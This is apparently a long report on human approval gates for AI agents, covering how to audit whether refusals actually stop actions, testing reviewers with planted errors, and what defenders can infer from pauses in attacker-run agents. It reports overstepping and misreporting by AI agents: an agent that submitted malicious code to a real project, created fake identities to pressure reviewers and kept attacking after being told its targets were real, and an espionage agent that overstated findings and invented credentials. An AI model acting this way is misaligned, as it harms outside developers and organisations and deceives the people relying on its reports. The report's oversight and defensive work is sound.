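The user studies support much of this. People with time, training and full access to the code still left most of the hidden faults in the work they handed over, and felt sure of that work. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise complain that rules such as the AI Act rest on the assumption that oversight is feasible, without a close look at what it involves.

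Other researchers accept that overseers often fail but draw a different conclusion. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective under four conditions: the overseer must have enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, self-control, and suitable intentions for the role. On this view, the failures that Green collected are a reason to supply whichever conditions were missing. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, wants institutions to plan for fallible overseers as democracies plan for fallible officials, for instance by having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone holds the role.

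Green's objection is probably strongest for the decisions he had in mind. An official who reviews a prediction that someone will commit a crime can't check it that day, but the head of operations can check whether a customer's last order appears in both databases before approving the deletion. A gate on the deletion is therefore more promising, although the hidden faults show that a reviewer who can check won't necessarily do so.

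His demand for evidence is still justified after the replies, because a company can't learn from any of the four conditions how much its own reviewers catch. Until it has measured that, it should assume a low catch rate when estimating a gate's value, and spend first on measures that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as backups.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the maintainer of a public software project refused harmful code submitted by an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents through a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The project had nothing to do with the exercise, but an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted the code and used invented identities to press for its acceptance. This was the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*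 (2026), which records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malicious code. Two accounts run by the agent argued with him, and Demir, who didn't know he was dealing with an AI, began to doubt his judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used another AI model to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

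They were in a much better position than most reviewers. They could inspect the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description. They had no deadline for deciding, so Demir could stop arguing and run a test. The maintainer could keep the code out simply by not accepting it, and no manager was waiting for the change.

The outcome was still not secure, because persistence and plausible answers can persuade people. In another incident, an agent replied to every objection to a faulty patch for Anaconda, a Linux installer, until a maintainer gave in and merged it. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. A single refusal also can't show how often maintainers catch such changes, and this one became known partly because it succeeded.

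Objections did not make the agent give up either. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises analyses that AISI and Anthropic published in October, the same model kept attacking a real project even after being told that its targets were real. The maintainer controlled only what entered the project. The agent kept its internet access for three days after the unsanctioned activity began. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff shut down every run within about an hour.

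## Testing whether a refusal stops the action

A maintainer who refuses a code change can check the project and see that the code isn't there, but a reviewer at an approval gate often sees only the word "Refused". That word confirms the reviewer's click, not that the action was stopped. If the refused action was an email to a customer, someone has to check the outbox to find out whether it was sent.

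A company needs to audit the software to estimate the stop rate, which is the share of refusals that stop the action. It also needs to test reviewers with planted errors to estimate the catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests they refuse.

### An audit in five steps

The audit needs a copy of the system with made-up records and a test mailbox, because if the gate fails the test, the agent will carry out the action.

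1. List each gate and the effect it guards. Describe the effect as something a person can look up, such as the number of rows in the old database, and list every other route by which the agent could cause it.
2. Run a case and approve the request. Check that the effect happens, and that it happens only once.
3. Restore the starting state, run the same case and refuse. Check for the effect while the request is waiting, just after the refusal and again at the end of the job.
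4. Repeat the run without a clean refusal. Leave the request unanswered, cancel the job, or switch off a program that the gate depends on.
5. Approve the request, then change something the approval relied on before the agent acts. Check that the agent stops and asks again.

The approved run is a control, because a test with refusals alone would give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored two trivial strategies on 100 cases. Doing nothing prevented all 100 refused actions but completed none of the approved ones, while doing everything completed every action, whether approved or refused.

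In the third step, the test has to let the agent keep working after the refusal, because it may find another way to carry out the refused action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automatic checker that gives the agent the reason for a refusal and tells it not to retry the same operation in another form. The agent might not follow that instruction, so the auditor should both search the log for the refused command and count the rows in the database.

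The fourth step finds gates that stop working when something they depend on fails. Jarmak describes how scripts could bypass her own approval queue when components were missing. Another of her safeguards was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking them when one program wasn't installed.

### Decisions that get lost

Deng and colleagues ran paired tests at the level of the AI model that chooses the actions, the framework that schedules them, and the workflow that connects a decision to an outside service.

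At the first level, three models each handled 100 cases from a simulated online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. They carried out no refused action in 300 cases, but left seven of the 300 approved cases unfinished. In one of the seven, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which already had approval. In another, it put off an approved exchange until later in the conversation and then lost track of it. In a third, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which was arguably right.

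After an approval, the agent has to keep track of what remains to be done, whereas a refusal only requires it to leave something alone. Losing track can also cause harm. If the head of operations approves withdrawing the agent's extra access and nothing happens, the agent keeps that access while everyone believes it is gone.

The losses were much larger at the second level. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, carried out none of 672 refused actions, but it also omitted 336 of 672 approved ones. The omissions occurred in jobs that split into parallel branches or chose between routes. After a pause for approval, the framework still had the decision and the data, but the approved step was missing from its list of pending work. When the researchers repaired that list, all 672 approved actions went through. The runs repeat 42 cases in different arrangements, so a company's loss rate could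 be far from half, with every approved action lost in one workflow and none in another.

Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower fault. When a reviewer approved two cancellations in a single reply, the framework carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three models, but never when the reviewer approved them in separate replies.

Refusals failed only at the third level. Deng and colleagues tried 100 public workflows from n8n, the automation platform, and could compare approval with refusal in 59 of them. Four of the 59 (6.8 per cent) carried out the protected action after a person chose "Reject". Three of these waited for the person's answer, but no later step checked it. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its refusal route, but that route set the status to "Approved".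 Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

All four would pass an inspection that only looks for a gate in front of the action. Tang and colleagues used that kind of inspection to estimate that about 4 per cent of n8n templates have an approval step, so the share with a working gate may be lower.

### Actions that run beside the gate

Frameworks save time by running several actions at once, and an approval pause may hold back only one of them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, five of which can pause before an action. In all five, an action in a parallel branch took effect while the approval request was still waiting. Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for one of the five, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate went ahead during the pause, and none of the 363 scheduled after the gate did.

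In 215 of 1,200 runs with live models and tasks chosen to provoke the problem, an action ran despite the approval pause. Khan put the pause on one branch and the action on another, so the action arguably had no gate of its own. But a head of operations who refuses a request to "finish the migration" means to stop both the deletion and the customer email, and the email may already have been sent.

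The problem seems rarer in ordinary work. In customer-service tasks that Khan didn't write, none of 71 batches of actions combined a guarded action with a harmless lookup, the pattern behind the 215 escapes. But GPT-4o, an old model, issued two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 batches. A separate program that held every action until the reviewer decided eliminated the escapes in the 1,200 runs.

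Khan also found actions that took effect after the software had reported a job as cancelled. In LangGraph, some actions ran twice because the framework repeats a step from its beginning after an approval. If that step sends the customer email just before pausing for approval, every customer gets the email twice. An auditor who checks for the effect only once, right after the decision, could miss both faults.

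### Consent that goes stale

An approval may rest on conditions that no longer hold when the agent acts. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, another agent framework. The reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance. The transfer still went through in all four cases with each of the three models.

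In a second test, the reviewer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. The old transfer went through every time, because the framework acted on the stored approval before it processed the new message. The researchers built these few cases to trigger the fault and adapted the test for two of the models, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the fault occurs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design prevents some stale approvals. It stores a fingerprint of the action and ties each approval to the version of the company's rules then in force. A later action can reuse an approval only if the recorded circumstances match and the original reviewer still has the required authority. But a transfer can match its approval exactly and still break the balance condition.

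The program that carries out the action therefore has to recheck such conditions itself. For the deletion, it has to check the row counts and whether any other program has read the old database since the approval. A withdrawal should also cancel the stored approval directly, because a message to the agent may arrive too late.

### How much a clean audit proves

A gate that never stops a refused action will fail the first paired run, but an occasional fault is harder to find. If 3 per cent of refusals failed at random to stop the action, 100 trials would still have a 4.8 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of revealing no failures.

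Deng and colleagues report an upper bound of 3.7 per cent for each model, which had no leaks in 100 trials. The figure comes from the Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. With no failures in n trials, its upper limit is

z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With 100 trials, that is 3.84 / 103.84, or 3.7 per cent. (The 3/n rule used earlier for clean deletions gives 3 per cent, because it allows for error in one direction only.) Bringing the limit down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,800 clean trials.

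The formula assumes independent trials, but repeating one test on unchanged software mostly produces the same result. A team will probably learn more from 30 runs with different routes, timings and faults than from thousands of repeats of one run.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A company can measure the catch rate by adding known harmful requests to the ordinary queue. One might name the wrong database, and another might ask for a role with far more access than the job needs. Approving a planted request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The company should tell the reviewer straight afterwards that the request was planted, so that nobody acts on false information.

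Regulators suggest similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information.

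Suppose the reviewers refuse 12 of 30 planted errors. The catch rate, r, is 12/30, or 40 per cent. The Wilson interval is

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 30, this comes to (0.464 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or about 25 to 58 per cent. With 48 caught out of 120, the interval would narrow to between 32 and 49 per cent. If the reviewers catch 17 of 30 in the next quarter, the rise from 40 to 57 per cent could easily be due to chance.

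Collecting results on even 30 planted errors takes a long time. If the company plants one for every ten genuine requests, and each migration produces four genuine requests, it needs 75 migrations. A small team will have to pool its reviewers' results, which hides differences between them. A special exercise full of errors would be quicker, but reviewers who expect errors catch more of them.

### What airports learned from planted threats

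Airports have long used this method. Software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real baggage and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average catch rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. But the 51 screeners who rated 600 of the images judged about a third unrealistic in some way. A typical example was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it.

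Some screeners may therefore be recognising the test instead of the threat. They have a reason to learn to spot tests, because EU rules require retraining for those who score below a minimum. A planted request in the migration should come from the same agent, in the same format and at the same time of day as a genuine one.

Planting errors to measure behaviour also changes that behaviour. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students searched screens of letters for a T that appeared in only one trial in ten. They found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added trials that contained a T and told the students afterwards that it had been there. A later experiment suggested that the gain came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback alone.

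This is a good reason to plant errors, but the catch rate may fall again if the company stops planting them. In a test with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind was planted. Reviewers used to looking for wrong database names may be no better at noticing excessive access. Searching for letters is also very different from judging a deletion, and the researchers added one planted trial for every five ordinary ones, far more than most companies would tolerate.

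Some of the planted errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may notice omissions better, but a deletion request that leaves out the invoice program would be a sensible test.

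A company should also count false alarms, which Litvak didn't do. A reviewer who refuses every request would catch all 30 planted errors but also stop the migration. Someone who knows the work should therefore check a sample of ordinary refusals to see how many were wrong.

### Measures for everyday use

Between tests, a company can follow a few figures that the approval software already records. None of them is much use alone.

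| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slow reviewer was checking anything | Leave the request open before approving it |
| Queue age (the wait of the oldest request) | Too many requests or too few reviewers | Whether reviewers read the requests they clear | Approve without reading, or let requests expire |
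| Refusal rate | A sudden change in the agent, the work or the reviewers | Whether the refusals were right | Refuse harmless requests to meet a target |
| Planted-error catch rate | How many known errors reviewers refuse | How they do on unfamiliar kinds of error | Learn to recognise the tests, or refuse everything |

Time per decision is most useful for detecting when reviewers decide too quickly to have read the request. If a request takes 40 seconds to read and the median decision takes three seconds, reviewers aren't reading it. Once decisions take long enough for reading, a rise or fall in the time doesn't show whether review has improved. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found errors faster with a new display but were hardly more accurate, so a company that judged the display by speed would have overrated it.

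Queue age helps with staffing, but a shorter queue is good news only if the catch rate holds steady.

A low refusal rate can mean that the agent performs well, that the reviewer is inattentive, or that the reviewer sees problems but is afraid to object. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may not overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

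The catch rate helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose reviewers refuse five requests out of 1,000, and a later check finds that four of those refusals were right. If the catch rate is 40 per cent, there were about ten harmful requests, and reviewers approved about six of them. If the true catch rate is between 25 and 58 per cent, they approved between three and 12. The uncertainty is wider than this range, because four is a small number and genuine errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

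The approval rate can also hide corrections. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its dates or its target. The approval rate is 100 per cent, although the agent would have made a mistake each time without the reviewer. The software should therefore record edits separately from plain approvals, and record any approved action that someone later had to reverse. If reversals and unedited approvals both rise, the company has a reason to tighten its gates.

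For decisions about people, a reviewer without influence can also be a legal problem. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites European guidelines under which a decision still counts as based solely on automated processing if someone routinely applies a system's output without any actual influence on the result. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers lack influence, but a company with no other evidence would find it hard to show that they have any.

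### When to remove, move or replace a gate

If a refusal doesn't stop the action, the company should revoke the agent's permission to perform it until someone has repaired the gate and the paired runs succeed. A faulty gate is worse than none, because people will rely on it. Jarmak's rule is to repair or remove any gate whose reviewer can't stop the action or can't see the relevant evidence.

If the effect happens before or during the pause, the gate should be placed directly before the effect. The best place is usually the program that holds the password for the database or email service, since every route to that service has to pass through it.

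A gate may also need to move when no single request looks harmful. Hossain and colleagues argue that approving actions one at a time can't detect harm that builds up over several permitted steps. For example, an agent may be allowed to copy customer addresses into a spreadsheet and to email spreadsheets to a supplier, but not to give the supplier the addresses. The gate belongs at the email, and the approval request should show where the attachment's contents came from.

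When refusals stop the action but reviewers miss many of the actions they should refuse, whether to keep the gate depends on its value. If there is no automatic check, a $10 review would still save about $500 on each deletion at a catch rate of 25 per cent, the bottom of the interval. The company should keep that gate while it improves the request and tests again. It should remove the gate on minor edits and any gate that loses money even at 58 per cent, the top of the interval.

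A hard block, which no reviewer can lift by clicking "approve", is the better choice when the job doesn't need the action, or when the company couldn't survive the loss and its reviewers still miss a large share of planted errors. If a deletion has to be done, the agent can prepare it and a person can run it with a password the agent doesn't have. The person can still make a mistake, but the agent can no longer act on a lost, stale or misread approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this arrangement was normal before agents, when the person who approved a code change usually held the credential to merge it.

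Frequent correct refusals show that the reviewer is doing well, but also that the agent keeps proposing harmful actions, some of which will get past even a good reviewer. In its checklist, the EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The company should withdraw the agent from that kind of work until it has fixed the cause.

An audit applies only to the model and framework versions the company tested. A new model may group its actions differently, and a framework update may change what happens after a pause. Repeating the basic audit for the migration's four gates takes eight runs, one approval and one refusal per gate.

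## What defenders can infer from the timing of approvals

Every approval gate adds a pause to an operation, and someone outside the operation may be able to see it. This matters most when the agents belong to an attacker. Some attackers now run agents with approval gates, so an intrusion can go quiet while a person decides whether it should continue. The timing pattern of these pauses is the operation's gate cadence. A defender who could detect it might learn when the attacker's people are working and which decisions they make themselves rather than leave to the agents.

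### An espionage campaign with three approvals

The best-documented case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of each intrusion.

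People chose the targets. After that, they mainly kept three decisions:

- whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, where the agents stop looking at a system and break into it
- whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network
- which data to take and keep.

A company using the earlier criteria for reserved decisions would probably have picked similar points, because each step reaches further into someone else's systems and is hard to undo once an alarm goes off. But the operators also had reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that didn't work. A gate in an attacker's operation may therefore mean that the next step is risky, or only that the attacker doesn't trust the agent's report.

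### Minutes of review, hours of work

Anthropic published timings for two example sequences, one ending in a break-in and the other in the theft of data from a database. The last column shows review time as a share of the combined time for review and AI work.

| | Work by the AI | Review by a person | Human share of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% to 14% |
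| Taking data | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% to 14% |

The share ranges from about 1 per cent, for the shortest review and the longest run, to about 14 per cent, for the longest review and the shortest run. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, the share would be only 3 to 5 per cent.

Anthropic also puts human involvement at 10 to 20 per cent of total effort, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Effort includes setting up a campaign as well as approving its steps, so defenders can't infer from this figure how much the agent pauses. An operator who spends an hour choosing a target before the agent starts adds to the effort without causing any pause.

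Defenders can't tell from the published review times how long the agents were idle. If an agent finishes at 2 a.m. and the approver starts work at 9 a.m., a ten-minute review leaves a gap of seven hours and ten minutes. But the agents worked on several targets at once, so total activity could stay high while one target waited. Anthropic released time ranges for two examples and no log of requests, so nobody outside the company can measure the actual timing of approvals in the campaign.

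### Who can see the pauses

The company that provides the AI model, the organisation under attack and an outside investigator each see a different part of the same operation.

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's requests, their exact times, and every target attacked through the same account | Work done with other companies' models, or approvals given outside the conversation |
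| Attacked organisation | Actions on its own systems and their times | The approver, the other targets, or what the agent does elsewhere |
| Outside investigator | What the other two share, and some public or network traces | Most of the timing |

The provider has by far the best view of approvals. If an operator types one into the conversation, the provider can read it and doesn't need to infer it. But GTG-1002 ran its agents through its own software, which managed the change from one phase to the next. If an operator gave approval in that software, the provider might see only a pause followed by a new task.

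Anthropic took the campaign's speed as proof that the AI was working autonomously. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. That speed is good evidence that a machine carried out the steps, but it doesn't show when, or whether, a person approved them.

A provider can also compare many operations. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. However, an account doesn't always correspond to one operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen access keys for a month, which mixed the attacker's requests with those of the keys' rightful owners. In such a record, the owners' ordinary requests could hide a pause in the attack, and an apparent pause could just mean that the attacker had changed keys.

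The attacked organisation has a narrower view. In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been running in an internal test of cyber abilities, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. A victim that can't identify the model from a full log will probably find it even harder to identify an approver who never touched its systems.

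### What a pause may mean

A pause just before an escalation, such as the first use of a stolen password, has at least three possible explanations. The attacker may have reserved that decision for a human, the approver may be off duty, or one approver may be handling many targets and have reached this one late.

An AI agent may pause during an intrusion because its operator has reserved a decision for a person, or because the person who approves its steps is away. If the decision is reserved, pauses should come before the same kinds of step across intrusions, and seldom before routine steps. If the approver is away, pauses should be long and should tend to end at the same time of day. That time may suggest a time zone, but a time zone covers many countries and people can work nights.

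If one person approves actions for several targets, pauses should lengthen as more targets become active, as in the queue model, and should end one after another. Suppose each target needs a 12-minute review after every four hours of AI work, with both figures near the middle of the published ranges for taking data. One person could then serve about 20 targets, so a single approver for 30 would have a permanent backlog. GTG-1002 had more than one operator, and Anthropic doesn't report how they divided the work. The pattern shows up only across targets, so several victims would have to pool their logs to see it, or the provider would have to look for it.

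Many pauses have nothing to do with approval:

- The model provider may limit how many requests an account can make, which halts the agent until the limit resets.
- The victim's computers may be off at night.
- The agent may need longer to plan a difficult step, or may be sorting stolen data on the attacker's own machines.

Pauses are especially hard for a defender to interpret when an agent takes longer over hard steps. Those steps are often the escalations, so the pauses fall in the same places as those caused by an approval gate. The victim sees no activity whether the agent is working elsewhere or waiting for a person.

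In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' activity varied widely from day to day even though nobody was approving it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took 3,779 actions on the first day, 1,135 on the second, 7,677 on the third, 3,892 on the fourth and 1,130 on the fifth. An investigator who expected an approval gate could easily have concluded from the 70 per cent drop on the second day that an approver was absent.

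### An inference with assumed figures

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pauses. Suppose a defender believes, before looking at the timing, that one in five intrusions of this kind has approval gates. The odds of a gate are then 1 to 4. The intrusion contains three escalations, and a pause comes before each of them. The defender assumes that a visible pause precedes an escalation with probability 0.8 if there is a gate and 0.3 if there isn't. If the pauses are independent, the new odds are

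(1/4) × (0.8/0.3)³ = 4.74

Odds of 4.74 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.74/5.74, or about 83 per cent. The defender's estimate would have been 40 per cent after one pause and 64 per cent after two.

All of these figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. The 0.3 is the easiest to check, because the defender can count how often the agent pauses before ordinary steps in the same intrusion. If it pauses before 70 per cent of them, 0.7 is a better guess, and three pauses raise the probability of a gate only from 20 to 27 per cent.

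The defender also has to count the escalations that had no pause. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, so two pauses and one uninterrupted escalation leave a probability of 34 per cent. The uninterrupted escalation would be easy to overlook, particularly if the defender decided which steps were escalations after looking at the gaps. A fair test would fix the list of escalations before looking at the timing.

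The weakest assumption is that the pauses are independent. Suppose that, without a gate, there is a 10 per cent chance that a rate limit or the attacker's office hours cause a pause before all three escalations, and that other causes keep the chance of any single pause at 0.3. The probability of three pauses without a gate is then about 0.11, instead of 0.3³, or 0.027. This lowers the probability that there is a gate from 83 to 54 per cent. In the worst case, one cause decides all three pauses with or without a gate, so they count as a single observation and the probability of a gate is 40 per cent.

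More pauses from the same night therefore help less than the formula suggests. Pauses from different days, or from different victims of the same attacker, would be better evidence, because a rate limit is less likely to explain them all.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an outsider can detect approval gates from pauses in an agent's activity. The closest studies are about telling whether a person or a machine is acting, or which agent is running.

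In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) considered timing as one of several ways to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They expect human-directed AI to show a "hybrid tempo", close to gate cadence, in which an operator gives a command and waits for the result before giving the next. But all three experts they asked doubted that timing would be reliable. One pointed out that attackers had learned to randomise their timing as soon as defenders started looking for regular intervals. Another expected a rogue AI to operate during office hours deliberately. The third thought that an agent with no deadline might happen to show human-like timing.

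Bollinger and colleagues rate timing as the least reliable of their behavioural signals and prefer to look at what an intruder produces, such as far more work than the goal requires. These are expert judgements, and the researchers didn't test any of the signals on real intrusions. One reason testing is hard, according to one of the experts, is that security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, since it makes no difference to stopping it.

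Experiments on typing support the experts' doubts. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) examines devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. Existing defences mostly look for typing that is too fast or too regular, and attackers evade them by slowing down or varying the delays. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) tested forged timing against detectors that use typing rhythm to decide whether a person wrote a text. It concluded that the weakness was structural, so a better algorithm wouldn't remove it.

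Pauses at approval gates are harder for an attacker to remove than pauses in typing, because the agent has to wait for each decision. To hide a real pause, the attacker has to slow the agent down elsewhere or give it other work in the meantime, which would slow the attack somewhat. False pauses are easy to add, however, and could mislead a defender.

Timing has worked better when combined with other evidence. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up deliberately vulnerable servers to attract attackers, and looked for AI agents by combining response times with hidden instructions aimed at language models. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents. Those numbers are two years old and almost certainly far too low for today. More recent work, such as *Say Shibboleth* (2026), tries to identify the model and surrounding software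 behind an attack, but that wouldn't show whether anyone was approving the attack's steps.

Defenders can also get timing from encrypted network traffic, because encryption hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that size and timing alone were enough to tell different agent activities apart. *ANT* (2026), a collection of recorded agent traffic, shows bursts near the start of each new activity. From outside, an approval gate might look like a long quiet stretch before a burst.

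*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites two high accuracy figures. One method identified agents with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 would mean no misses or false identifications), and a benchmark identified the model with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy. But the observer needs a recording point on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and the result doesn't name a user. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) warns, based on earlier research on identifying websites, that laboratory performance may not carry over to real networks. The figures also don't measure how well an observer can tell that an agent has stopped to ask someone a question.

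A direct test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could run the same agent many times on a dummy network, with approval gates in half the runs and rate limits and ordinary delays in all of them. Analysts would then try to identify the runs with gates from the victim's logs alone. Until someone does this, the 0.8 and 0.3 in the calculation are guesses.

### What a defender gains

While an attacker's agent waits for permission to use stolen passwords, the victim can change them. But at the published speeds, reviews add at most a sixth to the agent's working time, so most of the time defenders have for containment is while the agent is working. A security team that needs half an hour to disable a set of accounts can't finish during a ten-minute review, though it can if the approver is asleep and the agent has to wait longer.

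A defender also can't be sure that a silence came before an escalation until the escalation has happened. In the example, the probability of a gate reaches 83 per cent after the third escalation, and if the three steps match GTG-1002's, the attacker is by then taking the data. The defender should therefore cut off a known intruder at once rather than wait for better evidence, whether or not a person is approving the steps.

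The inference could still help defenders decide what to do first. Suppose a company has found an intruder who paused before the break-in, and has learned from another victim that the same group also pauses before using stolen credentials. If the intruder has paused again, the company should probably reset passwords before studying how the break-in worked. That is the right order in many intrusions anyway, so the timing only adds a reason to hurry.

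The timing of an attacker's pauses may be more useful after an incident, when it can suggest which steps the attacker considers risky or doesn't trust the agent to take. An attacker has little reason to have people review a step that can't go wrong. If several victims find that a group always pauses before moving from one system to another, they could put their most sensitive alarms on that movement. But a step without a pause isn't necessarily harmless, since the attacker may have approved it in advance.

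An intrusion's total length can also rule out long waits for approval. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an intrusion that went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. No approver can have kept that operation waiting overnight, though there was time for several ten-minute reviews.

### When nobody approves

Gates in the middle of an intrusion may be becoming less common. The operations in the September 2026 report, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, range from close direction to none:

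- In a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, a person made each targeting decision while the AI carried out much of the work. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected data without anyone involved.
- Two criminal operations and the hacktivist's campaign ran agents against several victims in parallel, for hours or days at a time, with minimal human input.
- A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had 13 agents collecting mostly public material on a fixed schedule, with no person in the loop.

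According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its cases were the most notable it found, so they don't show what share of attackers use gates. Anthropic also found that people still make the decisions that matter most to them, particularly which targets to attack, how to make money from the results and whether the results are any good. Most of these decisions come before the intrusion starts or after it ends, so an attacker can keep close control of the operation without causing a pause the victim could see.

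People no longer have to be there for technical reasons either. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike its earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberately planted way in. As the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both of those OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

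| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder and responded. But the test shows that an agent can go from its starting access to full compromise without needing a person's decision.

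Such an operation has no gates, so it has no approval timing to analyse. The agent may still pause, and a defender who expects an approver will misread those pauses. The defender also has to lower the starting odds that an intrusion has a gate. If only one intrusion in 20 has one, the same three pauses give a 50 per cent probability of a gate instead of 83, even on the generous assumption that the pauses are independent.

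Speed alone gives attackers only a modest reason to drop their approval gates. Three reviews of 2 to 20 minutes each would add between six minutes and an hour to GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, or at most about 6 per cent. Attackers would gain much more from not having to keep an approver awake, or from running hundreds of intrusions at once. But an attacker who wants particular documents, or who fears that a clumsy step will expose the whole operation, still has good reason to review the agent's work before it continues. Espionage groups may well keep gates longer than criminals who attack whatever they can reach.

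Hugging Face detected its intruder without relying on a pause. The company uses an AI model to sort security alerts, and the connection between several alerts exposed the attack. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse the log in hours instead of the days it would normally take. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.
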